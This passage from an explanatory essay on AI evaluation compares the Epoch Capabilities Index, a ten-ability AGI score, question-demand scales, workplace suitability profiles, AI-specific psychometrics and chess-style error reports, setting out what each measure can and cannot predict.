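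Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4):

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) matter, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no human results, and an ECI of 150 does not correspond to any level of human ability.

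*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the index on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. That figure overstates how well the formula works, because the researchers had fitted it to the same scores.

Ho and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the index to predict METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models to fit a line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The line gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. METR's figures were 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, although these two models may have been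 among those used to fit the line.

The index can therefore predict a model's score on a test only after several other models have taken it, because the test's difficulty is unknown until then.

Some models' scores also differ consistently from what the index predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second dimension, much weaker and of borderline statistical significance, has at one end models that are good at working with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these are versions of Claude.

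Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large general dimension. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be training many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case the index would be a poor guide to an unusual task, because no developer would have trained for it. The evidence doesn't settle the question. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three underlying factors and another found only one.

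The ECI assumes that tasks are hard for a model if they are hard for other models, rather than if they are hard for people. This is more plausible for general-purpose models, which developers train in similar ways, but much less so for specialised ones. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

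### An average of ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the opposite approach and started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score an AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% would mean AGI.

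| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Systems with very different abilities can get the same total, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't necessarily mean that it had covered more than half the distance to AGI. A system with 5.7 points for every ability would also get 57%, but unlike GPT-5, it would retain some of what a user told it last week, and it would fail much of the mathematics that GPT-5 could do. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 23 came from reasoning, mathematics, hearing, and reading and writing, and none came from storing new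 memories.

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, both models would have received 0%. Neither rule suits every purpose. Someone who wants a proof checked may not care whether the model remembers it tomorrow, but someone who wants an assistant for a year-long project will care a great deal.

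Even the score for one ability can combine very different results. Both models got 4 points for memory retrieval. They earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues publish all these scores and emphasise how uneven they are, so the problem is mainly with quoting the total alone. The choice of abilities is a separate weakness, because the theory describes differences between people and has no separate score for some things that vary widely between models, such as whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

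The scores are also out of date, since GPT-5 is now more than a year old. The gap in memory storage may have lasted longer than some others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July based on a complex board game, and the first results suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience.

### Ability levels from the demands of each question

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to the percentage of high jumps an athlete has cleared. A coach who knows only that the athlete cleared 85% can't tell whether they can clear two metres, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. A benchmark score predicts little because it similarly depends on how difficult the questions were, and the remedy is to record the difficulty of each question.

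In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. A puzzle about what one character wrongly believes might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

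GPT-4o assigned the levels by following written descriptions and examples. On a sample of questions, the correlations between its levels and those agreed on by five people ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

The researchers then estimated each model's ability on each scale. For example, to estimate ability in natural science, they selected the questions whose demand for scientific knowledge was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand, fitted a curve, and took the level at which the model had a 50% chance of success as its ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3.

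The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 extra copies of every level-5 question, the model's score would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level would have stayed the same, and so would its ability. Unlike an ECI, an ability level also doesn't change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

A profile can explain a failure as well as predict it. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 for four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2, even though the model's average level is higher than the question's average demand.

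Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict its chance of success on a question. The inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table shows discrimination, or how well the predictions separate successes from failures. Random predictions would score 0.50.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
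|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained to predict success from the question's text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The language model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The demand levels predicted success no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predicted it better on new benchmarks, where a user most needs a forecast. An average score cannot distinguish the questions a system is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer.

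Discrimination for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the weaker GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think that forecasts get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their questions cover too few combinations of demands. They also had very few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so a useful profile of them would need many harder questions.

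*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. That figure probably refers to discrimination on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. A discrimination of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of the predictions were right.

People wrote the scales, but the levels don't depend on how many people fail a question, so a model may have a high level where most people have a low one. The method still assumes that questions with the same demands are about equally hard for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of 18 models failed one of four near-copies of a spatial question and mostly solved the other three. All four would probably get the same demand levels, and so the same forecast.

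### Matching six systems to workplace tasks

In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues used demand levels to study which work to give to an AI system. They began with 18 abilities that employers usually take for granted in adults, such as working memory and understanding where objects are. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the demands of 19,535 benchmark questions. The researchers dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings for them differed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others.

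Most questions need more than one ability, so the researchers had to decide how strengths and weaknesses combine. They subtract each demand from the model's level for that ability to get a margin, m, and then calculate:

z = −ln(average of e^(−m)), chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The full formula also adds a constant to z, the same for every system, which this example leaves out. Suppose a model is 3 levels above a question's demands in language but 1 level below them in planning. Averaging the two margins would give 1, or a 73% chance of success. The formula gives 42% because it puts more weight on the weaker ability. Counting only the weaker ability would give 27%.

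Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The correlation between estimated and true levels averaged 0.84 across the eight abilities, and the lowest was 0.76. But the simulated answers came from the same formula the method assumes, so the check doesn't show that real models combine their abilities this way.

The six real systems, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles of similar shape. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest planning level, at 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

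These levels are approximate. The average level for factual memory, 5.6, is an extrapolation, because no question in the collection required more than about level 4. The low level for keeping track of objects (0.3) was also hard to separate statistically from the other abilities.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six types of work. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. Employees gave planning some of the highest weights for nearly every activity, but most of the systems were weak at it.

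The final suitability score is an average of a system's levels, weighted by these points. It can help people choose which jobs to try first, but it is not a probability of success, because employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the job demands. For example, planning could be the most important part of an easy job. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose pilot projects, not to replace them.

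### Tests designed for AI from the start

Ability profiles still use categories from human psychology. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose starting instead from the ways AI systems fail. Their "Machine Mindprint" would measure, among other things, whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it gives in to a user who is confidently wrong, and whether it can distinguish what it has read from what it has inferred. Testers would vary the wording, the social pressure and the length of the conversation, and would repeat the tests as the system changed.

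The advantage of a test designed for AI is validity, which means that it measures what its users want to know. For example, a legal test for AI could check for invented court cases, which a bar exam leaves out. Such a test also doesn't have to measure the same ability in people and models (measurement invariance), since no person has to take it.

A test designed for AI still needs to measure the same thing in different models. A question that exposes overconfidence in one developer's models might only reveal an unusual writing style in another's. Designing a test for AI doesn't guarantee validity either. In the questionnaire built from language models' own behaviour, four of the five dimensions failed to predict how the models behaved. *Machine Psychometrics* is a proposal, and it needs evidence that its measures predict behaviour. Measures of agent reliability, such as consistency across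 repeated runs, are more developed because they record actions instead of asking a model to describe itself.

This approach makes comparisons harder. An employer who learns that a model scored 0.7 for resisting false suggestions can't tell whether a new employee would do better. Giving people the same test would answer that, but would again raise the question of whether the test works the same way for people and models. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also want the tests to keep changing so that developers can't train models to pass them. Changing the tests makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, unless some secret questions stay the same.

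### A chess report with a test of fit

Chess makes it possible to keep the human scale and check whether it suits a particular player. The report described here is a construction from published methods, not an established format. It would extend the error counts that Chess Arena already lists beside its ratings, and would contain:

- the rating from results, calculated separately for weak, equal and strong opponents;
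- the IPR with the fitted s and c, next to the values typical of people with that IPR;
- the number of blunders per 100 legal moves, with the threshold, and the number of illegal moves per 100 turns;
- a test of whether the human model fits the player.

The test of fit can reuse the formula from cheating detection, but count errors of each size instead of moves that match an engine's top choice. In the invented example below, a program and people rated about 1600 both lose an average of 0.134 pawns per move over 2,000 moves. For simplicity, the chance of each size of error is the same in every position, and the losses are already scaled.

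| Loss on a move | Expected from people | Made by the program | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 1,080 | +6.4 |
| 0.1 pawns | 880 | 780 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 pawns | 200 | 60 | −7.5 |
| 2 pawns | 40 | 80 | +4.6 |

The last column allows for Regan's finding that the real variation is about 1.4 times what the model predicts. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The program's average loss is typical of a person rated 1600, but it has an 80% chance of making at least one two-pawn error in 40 moves, compared with 55% for the person.

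The tester should run the same test on games by people, because the human model's predictions are also slightly off for them. For players rated 1600, it predicted about one percentage point too many best moves. That is about 20 moves in 2,000, a tenth of the program's difference of 200.

Failing this test shows only that the program doesn't err like people of its rating. The next step is to fit s and c to the program's own moves and compare the predicted and actual errors again. If they match, the fitted pair describes the program well, even though the pair lies off the human line. If no pair makes them match, the report should leave out the IPR and print the table of errors instead.

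We can be more confident in a single rating for a player who passes both tests. Engines blunder less than people, even after adjusting for strength, so they might fail the first test and pass the second. A language model that mixes strong moves with basic mistakes might fail both, but nobody has published the fits that would show this.

### The price of more detail

Reporting results separately takes more data than reporting one average. Kramnik's IPR, estimated from 274 moves in a world championship match, had an uncertainty range of almost 600 points, and estimating rare errors as well takes far more moves than that. If a program makes no illegal moves in 2,000 turns, its true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would affect 6% of 40-move games. Showing that fewer than 1% of games are affected would take about 12,000 turns, or 300 games, without an illegal move.

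The shortage is worse for general-purpose models. Ho and colleagues estimated only one number per model, using 1,324 scores that filled about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Estimating 18 abilities from such scattered results would be much harder. Zhou and colleagues avoided the gaps by running every model on the same questions, but their approach needed nearly 290,000 demand ratings for the questions alone.

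A detailed report may also leave unclear which system is better. If one chess program blunders less and another makes fewer illegal moves, the choice between them depends on how much each kind of error matters to the user. A website that only pairs opponents for even games still needs a single number, and a rating based on results against similar opponents works better for this than a profile.

More data of the same kind won't reveal a failure that the test conditions never trigger. KataGo's two million games against its own networks didn't expose its weakness to encirclement, so an error profile based on those games would have missed it. A report on ability therefore needs a separate entry for deliberate searches for faults. The entry should include how much effort went into the search, since a brief search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are no faults. For KataGo, it would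 record how often the adversary won and how much computing power the adversary's training took.
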